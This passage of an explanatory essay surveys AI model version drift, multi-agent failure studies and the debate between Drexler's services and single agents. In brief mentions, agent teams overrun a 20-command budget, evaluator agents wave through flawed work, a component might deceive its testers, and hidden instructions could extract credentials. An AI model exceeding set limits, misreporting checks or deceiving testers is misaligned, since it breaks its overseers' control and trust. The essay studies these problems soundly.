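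At the rates in the September results, GPT-6 Astra would get 63 of 100 questions right and about 19 wrong, with 18 partial or missing answers. Argon would get 50 right and only 7 or 8 wrong, with about 42 partial or missing. A program designed for Argon needs a way to handle many missing answers, such as passing the question to a person. If its owner switches to Astra, the program will use that fallback less than half as often and accept more than twice as many wrong answers, even if the message format is identical.

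### Published documentation and stated conditions

Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine model providers published quantitative safety figures, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and only for some of its results. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were calling was the one in the document. The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical, because the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that nothing has changed.

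The published figures also need careful reading. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the company changed the hallucination rate in its blog post from 4.2 to 2 per cent within hours. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was about 50 per cent. The two tests measure different things, so both figures may be right, but a customer who saw only the 2 per cent figure would have a poor idea of how the model responds to questions it can't answer.

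A statement of operating conditions would be more useful than a single accuracy figure. The supplier of the drain program could promise that if 8 to 12 per cent of the photos show a blocked drain, 61 to 71 per cent of the flags will be right. The council could then see that the street survey was outside those conditions. Nobody could write such a statement for all the text that people might send to a general-purpose language model, but a team that uses the model for one narrow task could write one for that task if its test data resemble the real requests.

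### Detecting the change and testing again

Checking each input separately would catch a photo taken at night but not a change in the mix of photos. To catch that, somebody has to compare the live data as a group with the test data. The council could do this by counting flags, without knowing which were right. The program should flag about 135 of 1,000 complaint photos, and chance alone would seldom take the count below 110. It would flag about 58 of 1,000 survey photos.

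An alarm on that count would show that something had changed but not what. The program might also flag fewer photos because it was missing blockages in the dark, and two changes could cancel out and leave the count at 135. The comparison also needs a record of the original data, which some engineers in the Software Engineering Institute's study never received.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends retesting the model after each update, both on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from the earlier data. It measures drift as the share of requests for which two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the outcome changes for 30 of 1,000 saved requests, the drift is 3 per cent, and those 30 are the ones to inspect.

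This measure would miss the problem with GPT-6.2 Sol, which still answered the questions but left facts out. *RADE* therefore also checks whether the answers are correct. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared successive versions of the Qwen and Llama models, and its results suggest that there is no reliable shortcut for choosing which answers to check.

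The tests have to run often because the models change often. Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in seven weeks, the latest with four effort settings (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes the customer's own tests.

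A gate works only if the customer can keep using the old version while testing the new one. When a provider changes the model behind a fixed name, the new version starts answering requests before the customer can test it. The customer can still run the same tests on a schedule, but if they run nightly, a fault could affect users for up to a day before the tests catch it.

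## Trace studies and experiments: AI agents working together

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents, each with its own context, work on one task by exchanging messages or sharing files. A customer can test a new version of a model and still not know how it will behave in such a system. Researchers have studied these systems in two main ways. Some read traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did, and label the failures. Others run experiments in which they change how the agents share the work while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

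### 1,642 traces and 14 types of failure

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first read about 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then labelled the full set. In a check against human labels, the model found 77 per cent of the failures the experts marked, and 83 per cent of the failures it reported were correct.

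The 14 types form three groups. The group totals below are sums of the published shares.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
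| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one trace, a supervising agent kept failing to log in because another agent had not told it the required username format, and the supervisor never asked. Unspecified formats are also among the most common mistakes at ordinary software interfaces.

The share of interface failures depends on the definition, as it did with the AT&T faults. The largest type in the middle group, acting against one's own reasoning, can also happen to an agent working alone. Without it, the group's share falls to 19 per cent. The share is just under 10 per cent if it includes only cases where an agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or assumes instead of asking. It could also be higher than the published figure, since an agent may repeat a step because it was not told that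 another agent had finished. The traces include no single agents doing the same tasks, so they cannot show how many of these failures would also have happened with a single agent.

The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Some later papers, including *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), quote these as failure rates in production. The figures come from benchmark tasks run with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are a poor guide to how often commercial systems fail today.

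The researchers also changed the organisation of a team without changing its model. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, success rose by 9.4 per cent when the chief executive agent had the final say, and by 15.6 per cent when the researchers added a check of the program against the overall aim of the task. Before they added this check, reviewing agents had often checked little more than whether the code compiled, and in one case they approved a chess program that no agent had tested against the rules of chess.

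### Debates that end with the wrong answer

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, rather than dividing the work. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled 3,211 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. They found a failure to correct an error in 94.9 per cent of them, and a failure in how the group reached its decision, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4 per cent. A debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct an error, so the first figure is unsurprising.

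They also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, a comparison that accident investigators rarely make. Of these, 91.2 per cent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35 per cent, but the agents agreed too early in 71 per cent of the failed debates and only 20 per cent of the successful ones. Many failures first appeared in the second round, when the agents began reading each other's answers.

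Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions. Most of the agents were small open-weight models, so stronger models might have gained more from talking to each other.

### Teams against a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the comparison with a single agent that the traces lack. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using five set-ups:

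- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work alone, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: a coordinating agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid: a coordinator hands out the work, and the agents can also message each other.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. The table gives the single agent's average success and the relative change with the best and worst teams.

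| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
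| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In the financial tasks, one agent studied regulatory news while others read company filings and examined operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks involved little work that agents could divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

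Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, though office tasks were a small exception. Current models solve far more of these tasks than the models in the study did, so if the pattern still holds, teams should now help less often. But the 45 per cent figure comes from only six benchmarks, and it applies only when the team and the single agent have equal budgets.

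### What "17.2 times" measures

The same study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a central coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text of the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. They are hard to interpret, particularly because the study also records no coordination failures among independent agents, which had nothing to coordinate.

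A more familiar measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Averaged over the six benchmarks, this gives much smaller differences:

| Set-up | Failure rate | Compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 |

The independent teams failed about 18 per cent more often than a single agent, and the centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. The independent set-up was a weak form of teamwork because it had no step for comparing the agents' answers.

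Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict how well a set-up would perform. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler model, using only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full model picked the best set-up in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not been fitted to.

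### Differences that disappear on a second run

Small performance gaps between set-ups may be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two ways of warning agents about earlier failed attempts with a system that gave no warnings, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 100 customer-service tasks. On the first attempt there is nothing to warn about, so all three should perform about the same. Yet on that attempt, one warning version succeeded on 27 tasks where the other failed, and failed on 9 where the other succeeded, a gap of 18 percentage points. In a second run, the gap was 3 points in the other direction.

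The reported gains for seven of ten recently published coordination systems were smaller than the differences seen in this test. Those gains may still be real, because noise depends on the model and the tasks, and nobody has repeated the experiments in their original settings with this kind of check. But a gain of a few points from a single run is weak evidence of a real improvement.

Kim and colleagues' largest effects are probably reliable. The gain on financial tasks is 28 percentage points, averaged over nine models. The gain on office tasks is only 3.5 points. For software repair and command-line work, they used 20 tasks per combination, so each result is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had a similar problem when they compared five set-ups of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction markets. No difference between any two set-ups was statistically significant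 after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### One puzzle in two halves

A hard benchmark mixes the difficulty of the problem with the difficulty of working together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tried to separate them with 32 puzzles that one agent could usually solve. They split each puzzle so that neither half was enough to find the answer, and gave the halves to two copies of the same model, which could exchange messages. They defined the loss from collaboration as

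loss = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of the pair

Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partly correct answers. An agent that scores 0.9 alone and 0.7 in a pair has a loss of 0.2. The researchers tested 11 models and ran each puzzle 50 times in each arrangement, so chance affects the results much less than in a single run of 100 tasks.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two separate halves | Two agents, one half each | Loss |
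|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as a route through a maze | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational, such as questions about a family tree | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraints, such as a meeting schedule | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

The third column shows a control in which one agent received both halves of the puzzle and had to fit them together. It did almost as well as when it had the whole puzzle. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine the halves through conversation.

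More capable models lost less of their score when they worked in pairs. The weakest models lost about half. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.945 alone and 0.869 in a pair. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one agent. Newer models may therefore lose less, though the study did not include any from late 2026.

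Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four stages of a conversation:

1. Grounding. Every claim should come from something that one of the agents can see. In many failed conversations, an agent stated a fact that was in neither half.
2. Querying. An agent should ask for the particular facts it lacks. Some pairs took turns announcing what they knew and never asked a question.
3. Integration. Before anyone proposes an answer, one agent should write out the combined picture. One pair on a maze agreed on the first move and stopped there.
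4. Re-derivation. The other agent should work through the proposed answer before accepting it. In one case, an agent listed a square as blocked, sent its route through that square and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

Of the failed conversations, 67 per cent were missing at least two stages. Adding an instruction for each stage to the prompt recovered about 38 per cent of the loss (±14 points). One instruction required agents to give the source of every value, either their own half or the message in which their partner had stated it. The models had not changed, so at least part of the loss came from how they conducted the conversation.

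Each puzzle was small enough for one agent to solve and was split only for the experiment. The study cleanly measures the losses from splitting, but it cannot show whether splitting is worth those losses when a task is too big for one agent.

### Swapped axes and mismatched units

One of the failed conversations, between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, closely resembles a confusion of units. The puzzle was a street map on a seven-by-seven grid, and only the second agent could see the walls. It reported the wall at (3,1), meaning row 3 and column 1, as (1,3), and also swapped the coordinates of five other walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list of walls, so the pair planned their route around walls in the wrong places.

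As with the orbiter's thruster data, the receiver got well-formed numbers with nothing to show which convention they followed. Swapped coordinates are in one way harder to notice than a wrong unit. A wrong unit changes every value by the same factor, so somebody who knows roughly what to expect may see that the values are too small, whereas swapped coordinates on a square grid still give an ordinary position.

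The start at (0,0) and the goal at (6,6) are the same whichever number comes first, so the agents could agree on both and still be using different conventions. A test of the convention needs a point such as (3,1), which becomes a different position when the numbers are swapped.

### One metre that comes back as 1.016 metres

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an example of a unit error that becomes visible only when someone compares values around a loop. Three agents share information about one steel beam:

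1. The design agent records a length of 1 metre and passes it to the fabrication agent as 1,000 millimetres.
2. The fabrication agent converts this to inches, but divides by 25 instead of 25.4. It gets 40 inches, when the right answer is 39.37.
3. The cost agent correctly converts 40 inches to 1.016 metres.

Each number looks reasonable on its own. The error appears when the cost agent's 1.016 metres gets back to the design agent, which has 1 metre. Heng's general rule, which draws on earlier mathematics, is that a network of reversible conversions is consistent exactly when converting a value around every loop returns the original value.

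Checking only the independent loops is enough to cover every other loop. If all the parts are connected, directly or indirectly, the number of independent loops is the number of connections minus the number of parts, plus one. The three agents have one independent loop, and ten agents with all 45 possible connections have 36.

The check can still miss a mistake that two agents share. If the cost agent also used 25 millimetres to the inch, it would convert 40 inches back to exactly 1 metre. The check would pass, but the fabricated beam would be 16 millimetres too long. The flood-warning team's made-up metric file had the same flaw.

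Besides the illustrative beam example, Heng tested GPT-6 Sol on a related problem with real data. Different databases about academic conferences use different terms, and the model had to decide which terms meant the same thing. In 40 tasks, accepting a chain of matches that each looked reasonable would have made two distinct terms in one database equivalent. One agent that saw all the matches resolved every conflict, but when separate agents each saw only one pair of databases, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 tasks.

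A check of each pair found none of these nine conflicts, while a check of the whole network found them all. The agents' repairs were clumsy, though. They removed 47 matches to resolve the nine conflicts, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774. The single agent with the full view scored 0.803.

### What discussion cannot supply

A loop check works only if the agents have the values to compare. Heng's main theorem deals with information that none of them has. Let C(x) be the set of acceptable actions when the world is in state x, and let y be everything the decision maker can see. A rule that always chooses an acceptable action exists exactly when, for every view y,

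⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x that produce the view y

A rule can be right in all the situations that look the same only if they have at least one acceptable action in common. Suppose the flood-warning program receives a zero, which could mean that the river is dry or that the gauge is broken. If the program must report either "dry" or "broken", no rule can be right in both situations. If calling the duty officer is acceptable in both, the program can do that whenever it receives a zero.

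An agent acts the same way in situations it cannot tell apart, so a rule that always works must choose an action acceptable in all of them. Conversely, if such an action exists for every view the agent can have, a rule that chooses it will always work.

Suppose k situations look identical to an agent and no action suits more than one of them. If the agent guesses, it chooses each action with the same probability in all k situations. Its chances of success therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation its chance is no better than 1/k. Adding agents doesn't help if they only talk to each other, because their messages can contain only what they have already seen or worked out from it.

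The theorem is close to common sense, and Heng credits older versions of the idea. It applies equally to single agents and teams. It doesn't explain the losses on Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where each pair had all the facts between them but failed to use them. Designers can use it to recognize when to look for a missing fact instead of a better model.

Heng asked GPT-6 Sol to work out the current version of a setting from a log of 60 changes. With the whole log, the model was right in all 40 tasks. Heng then hid the last entry, which could have been any of three operations, and the model got between 12 and 17 right. Guessing would give about 13. Longer reasoning, a second agent that checked the work and a vote over five attempts made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

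A follow-up tested Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 80 new tasks. Both got all 80 right when they had the missing fact. Without it, Opus got at most 21 right and Haiku at most 6, both below the roughly 27 expected from random guessing. In 76 of the tasks, Haiku named the version from before the hidden entry, as if that entry had changed nothing. In these tasks, the hidden entry always changed the version.

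### A budget that nobody enforces

A team can have the information it needs and still break a rule that applies only to the whole group. Heng showed this with TeamBench, a set of tasks for a team of three agents: a planner, an executor that runs commands, and a verifier. One task limited the whole team to 20 commands. Heng ran three versions five times each with GPT-6 Sol.

| Version | Runs over the limit | Commands the team issued |
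|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | Median 70 |
| Team that could see the running count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| Software that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 allowed |

Showing the count helped a good deal, but it rarely kept the team within the limit. The zero in the last row was guaranteed because the software refused any command past the limit. Enforcing the limit did not hold up the work, and the teams got slightly higher partial scores than before. Giving the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 also kept every run within the limit.

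Heng's explanation is that no agent was responsible for the total. Five runs per version are too few to rule out a simpler explanation, that this model gives low priority to limits nobody enforces. A single agent with a matched budget stayed within it in all five runs, which slightly supports Heng's explanation, though Heng treats that result only as a reference. Heng also designed the software being tested.

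An earlier version of the experiment itself had an interface failure. The program that created the tasks chose limits between 15 and 30, the grader always used 20, and the software guard counted something different from both. The guard had no effect, and teams issued between 22 and 67 commands.

Timing also caused failures. In simulated telephone-support cases, Heng changed a customer's record after the agent had read it. Even with the usual checks in place, the agent acted on the old figure in all 10 cases. This never happened when software recorded what the agent had read and compared it with the current record before allowing a change.

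TeamBench also shows that a scoring rule can exaggerate a team's advantage. Teams passed 35.4 per cent of tasks, and fully informed single agents passed 15.9 per cent. But many single agents had failed only because they did not write the verifier's sign-off. When Heng counted those as passes, teams passed 36.0 per cent and single agents 31.1 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

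## One AI agent or many services: the arguments

The experiments with agent teams mostly measured how well different arrangements complete a task. Drexler preferred services partly because people might find them easier to test and control. Developers who prefer a single agent argue mainly that it performs better, so the two sides are often judging the designs by different criteria.

### Drexler's case for services

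Drexler argued against a picture of advanced AI in which one system keeps improving itself and pursues broad goals in the world. People gave two reasons for expecting such an agent. Self-improvement might produce one almost unavoidably, or an agent might be so useful that somebody would build it. Drexler answered the first by saying that separate tools can automate AI research without any of them modifying itself. On the second, he argued that people want particular tasks done, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service needs every ability, and a service that develops new services can supply whatever is missing.

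A service can still know a great deal. In a 2018 talk, Drexler imagined a translation program that understands history, chemistry and human motives because this knowledge improves its translations. The program takes in text, and its job ends when it returns the translation.

Drexler expects the safety benefits to come from the boundaries between services. Developers can limit what information each component receives, how long it keeps that information and how much computing it uses. They can test a component alone, or have an independent component check its work. He also thinks the results of such tests are easier to interpret, because a component inside an agent with its own goals might have an incentive to deceive the testers.

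One benefit he lists is reusing stable, well-tested components for new purposes. The Ariane 5 project did that with its inertial unit, so the benefit depends on someone checking the component's limits against its new use. AI components may not be stable, since providers can change a model without changing its name.

None of the 40 chapters in Drexler's report is mainly about mismatches between services. He proposes that some services coordinate others and give the user a single, seamless interface. He also suggests representing tasks and services as points in a shared numerical space, so that software can match a request to suitable services. This matching might find a river-forecasting service, but it would not show whether the forecasts are in feet. He does warn that interactions among services could produce harmful, agent-like behaviour, and says that ways to avoid this need further study.

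### The case for one agent

Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he discusses two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Each knows only what the main agent told it, so the pieces may look as if they came from different games.

Giving both agents the full history helps, but it isn't enough if they work at the same time, because each makes decisions the other can't see, such as which style to use. Yan therefore prefers agents to work in sequence, so that each can see everything the previous one did.

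This is almost the opposite of Parnas's advice to hide each module's decisions from the others. Both can be right. Parnas's method works when a designer can find decisions that only one module needs to know, such as how to store lines of text, whereas the visual style of a game affects every part of it.

Yan accepts that a long task can outgrow the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. Cognition trained a separate model to choose what to keep. Yan also sees less risk in subagents that only read code and report back, although their reports can still conflict.

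Yan and Drexler disagree less than they seem to. Devin does a bounded task that somebody gives it, so it is a service in Drexler's sense even if one agent does all the work. Yan and Drexler could both be satisfied with a world of many such agents, each doing a fairly large job.

### What developers have reported

Anthropic has published advice both for and against dividing work among several agents. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that the company's multi-agent research system did substantially better than single agents on complex research. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most teams building multi-agent systems start with a lead agent that gives bounded subtasks to subagents, but warns that important details often get lost after several handovers through the lead agent. By October, *Building agents* (2026) was advising developers on when to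 use fewer subagents and move their work back into the main agent.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he reports that they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and that the compiler can build the Linux kernel. At first, many separate tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was one big task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

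Carlini found a way to divide the task among agents again. In each trial, an established compiler compiled most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler compiled the rest, which were chosen at random. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs. Carlini still needed another method to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

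Two comparisons from late 2026 found that teams of agents cost much more than single agents and usually gained little. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from specifications. Parallel subagents passed 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than a single agent, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent achieved most of it when Zhang added one sentence telling it to examine a working reference program first. The gain was smaller with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, because single agents checked more of their own work.

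Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams for two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

For coding, then, a single agent currently looks like the better default unless the work divides easily. These results don't show which design is easier to inspect, though Zhang found that teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which might help human readers.

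### Does one agent remove the interfaces?

A single agent that writes both flood-warning programs is less likely to use metres in one and feet in the other. But if it wrongly believes that the gauge reports feet, both programs will misread the gauge in the same way.

An agent can also fail to connect the parts of its own work. An engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple video games. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the link between their definitions and the code that ran the game was broken.

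The engineer also tried a team with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what the finished work should do and how to test it. One stage had 27 test criteria. The team produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The engineer ran each set-up only once, so the comparison is only an illustration. With the next model, Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator check the work at the end.

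Long tasks create another interface, between an agent and its own later sessions. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as their context fills up. Software can summarise the work so far and let the agent continue from the summary. If the summary records that the river program is finished but omits that it writes metres, the later session lacks that information, just as a separate team might. Frequent fresh starts may still be worthwhile, because in Zhang's longer runs, a single agent that periodically started a new, empty conversation made faster early progress than one that resumed the old one.

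A single agent also has interfaces with its tools and with the application around the model. A poor tool description can mislead one agent as easily as a team. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working application, 70 per cent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13 per cent said it took almost no effort. Undocumented assumptions about the old model are a likely reason for the extra work, though some of the time may have gone into tests that any change would need.

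A single agent removes the boundary Yan worries about most, which is between workers who make decisions at the same time. The other boundaries remain, and a long task adds new ones.

### Checking hidden assumptions

Engineers can check the messages that pass between two services. For example, software can reject a river level that has no unit, and an engineer can read the message log afterwards. They can't put the same kind of check inside a model, so testers have to work out which unit it uses by giving it inputs for which metres and feet would lead to different answers.

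The advantage of services is limited to what passes between them. The unannounced decisions Yan describes never appear in a message. Even a visible mistake can go unnoticed, as when an agent in Sun and colleagues' map puzzle swapped the coordinates of the walls.

Boundaries can also help when there is only one agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs Claude on long tasks. At first, the service kept its control software, the workspace where Claude ran code and the session record in one container (an isolated software environment). From outside, engineers could not tell a bug in the control software from a lost network message or a failed container. They could not easily look inside either, because the container often held customers' data.

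Anthropic separated the three parts. A dead container now appears as a failed tool call, and if the control software crashes, a new instance can continue from the session record. Anthropic also moved login credentials out of reach of the code that Claude writes. Before that, an attacker could have hidden instructions in something Claude read to try to make it reveal the credentials. This is the company's own account, and it concerns faults around the model rather than mistaken beliefs inside it. Still, it suggests that a designer can build a system with one agent and many inspectable boundaries.

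Drexler's other safeguard, having one service check another, works only if the two make different mistakes. In the game-building experiment, early versions of the evaluator found real problems but treated them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to revise its instructions several times to make it stricter. The builder and the evaluator were both Claude, and copies of one model may share a blind spot, just as the two inertial units on Ariane 5 shared a software error.

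### Must the integrator be a general agent?

A person or a system has to make the services work as a whole. If that requires understanding everything the services do, the coordinator could turn out to be the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Audience members at Drexler's talk raised related objections. One asked when services with increasingly high-level goals become agents. Drexler replied that there is no sharp line, and that many services, such as self-driving cars, are already agents with bounded goals. Another asked whether a system that could learn and do everything would be more competitive. Drexler doubted that this made sense as one task, because he could not see what single objective would train a system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis.

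Language models have weakened that second answer. One model can now translate, write code and answer chemistry questions, so breadth is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2018. But people can still use a broad model for one bounded task at a time, so the first answer still holds.

The coordinator has to understand less when the work is more predictable. On a shared aircraft computer, the integrator fills in the tables before the flight, and a fairly simple kernel enforces them. Some AI services could be coordinated the same way. In one of Anthropic's examples, agents review each proposed change to a program for security, test coverage and style. People can decide those steps and their limits in advance.

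Anthropic's example of security alerts is different because nobody knows beforehand which investigations an alert will need. The coordinator needs broad understanding to interpret each finding, choose what to do next and notice when two results conflict. Drexler said he would tend to call a system an agent if it is goal-directed, makes plans and interacts with the world, and this coordinator meets all three criteria.

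As a safeguard, he proposes that AI systems offer options and leave strategic choices to people. He thinks there is usually time for this because strategy unfolds slowly, but an attack on a computer network may not leave enough time.

The objection seems right that a coordinator may need to know how all the services fit together, but it is weaker as an argument for giving the coordinator broad authority. The coordinator doesn't need every password, an unlimited budget or a goal that continues after the task ends. It's unclear whether such limits would hold for a much more capable coordinator, and Drexler himself sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

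### Performance and control

A design that keeps working when parts of it fail may be harder to shut down. Anthropic notes that when agents coordinate only through a shared store of information, the others continue if one stops. With a central coordinator, a single failure halts everything. The shared store suits an operator who wants to avoid interruptions, while the central coordinator suits one who may need to stop the system quickly. Agents that share a store can also keep responding to each other without making progress, so Anthropic recommends a time limit or another rule for ending the work.

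High output also makes inspection harder. Carlini's team wrote its compiler in two weeks, at about 7,000 lines a day, far more than one person could review carefully. Carlini was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

### Measurements that would help

The two sides agree that handovers can lose information and that one agent can do a bounded job. Their remaining disagreements are mostly testable.

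| Disagreement | Useful measurement |
|---|---|
| Do handovers lose more than long contexts do? | Compare one agent with several at equal cost, while varying the length of the task and the number of handovers |
| Do separately tested services stay reliable when joined? | Predict the success rate of the whole from those of the parts, then measure it |
| Do boundaries help people find errors? | Plant the same errors in both designs and give inspectors equal time to find them |
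| Does a coordinator need wide authority? | Remove its permissions one at a time and record how many tasks still succeed |
| Which design is easier to stop? | Order a stop at random moments, then count later actions and half-finished changes |

For the second test, suppose a task needs five services that each succeed 98 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the task should succeed about 90 per cent of the time. A measured rate of 75 per cent would suggest failures at the interfaces between services, provided the separate tests used realistic inputs.

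The planted errors in the third test should include assumptions that don't appear in any message, such as a unit of measurement that each service assumes. If every planted error were visible in a message, the test would be biased towards services.
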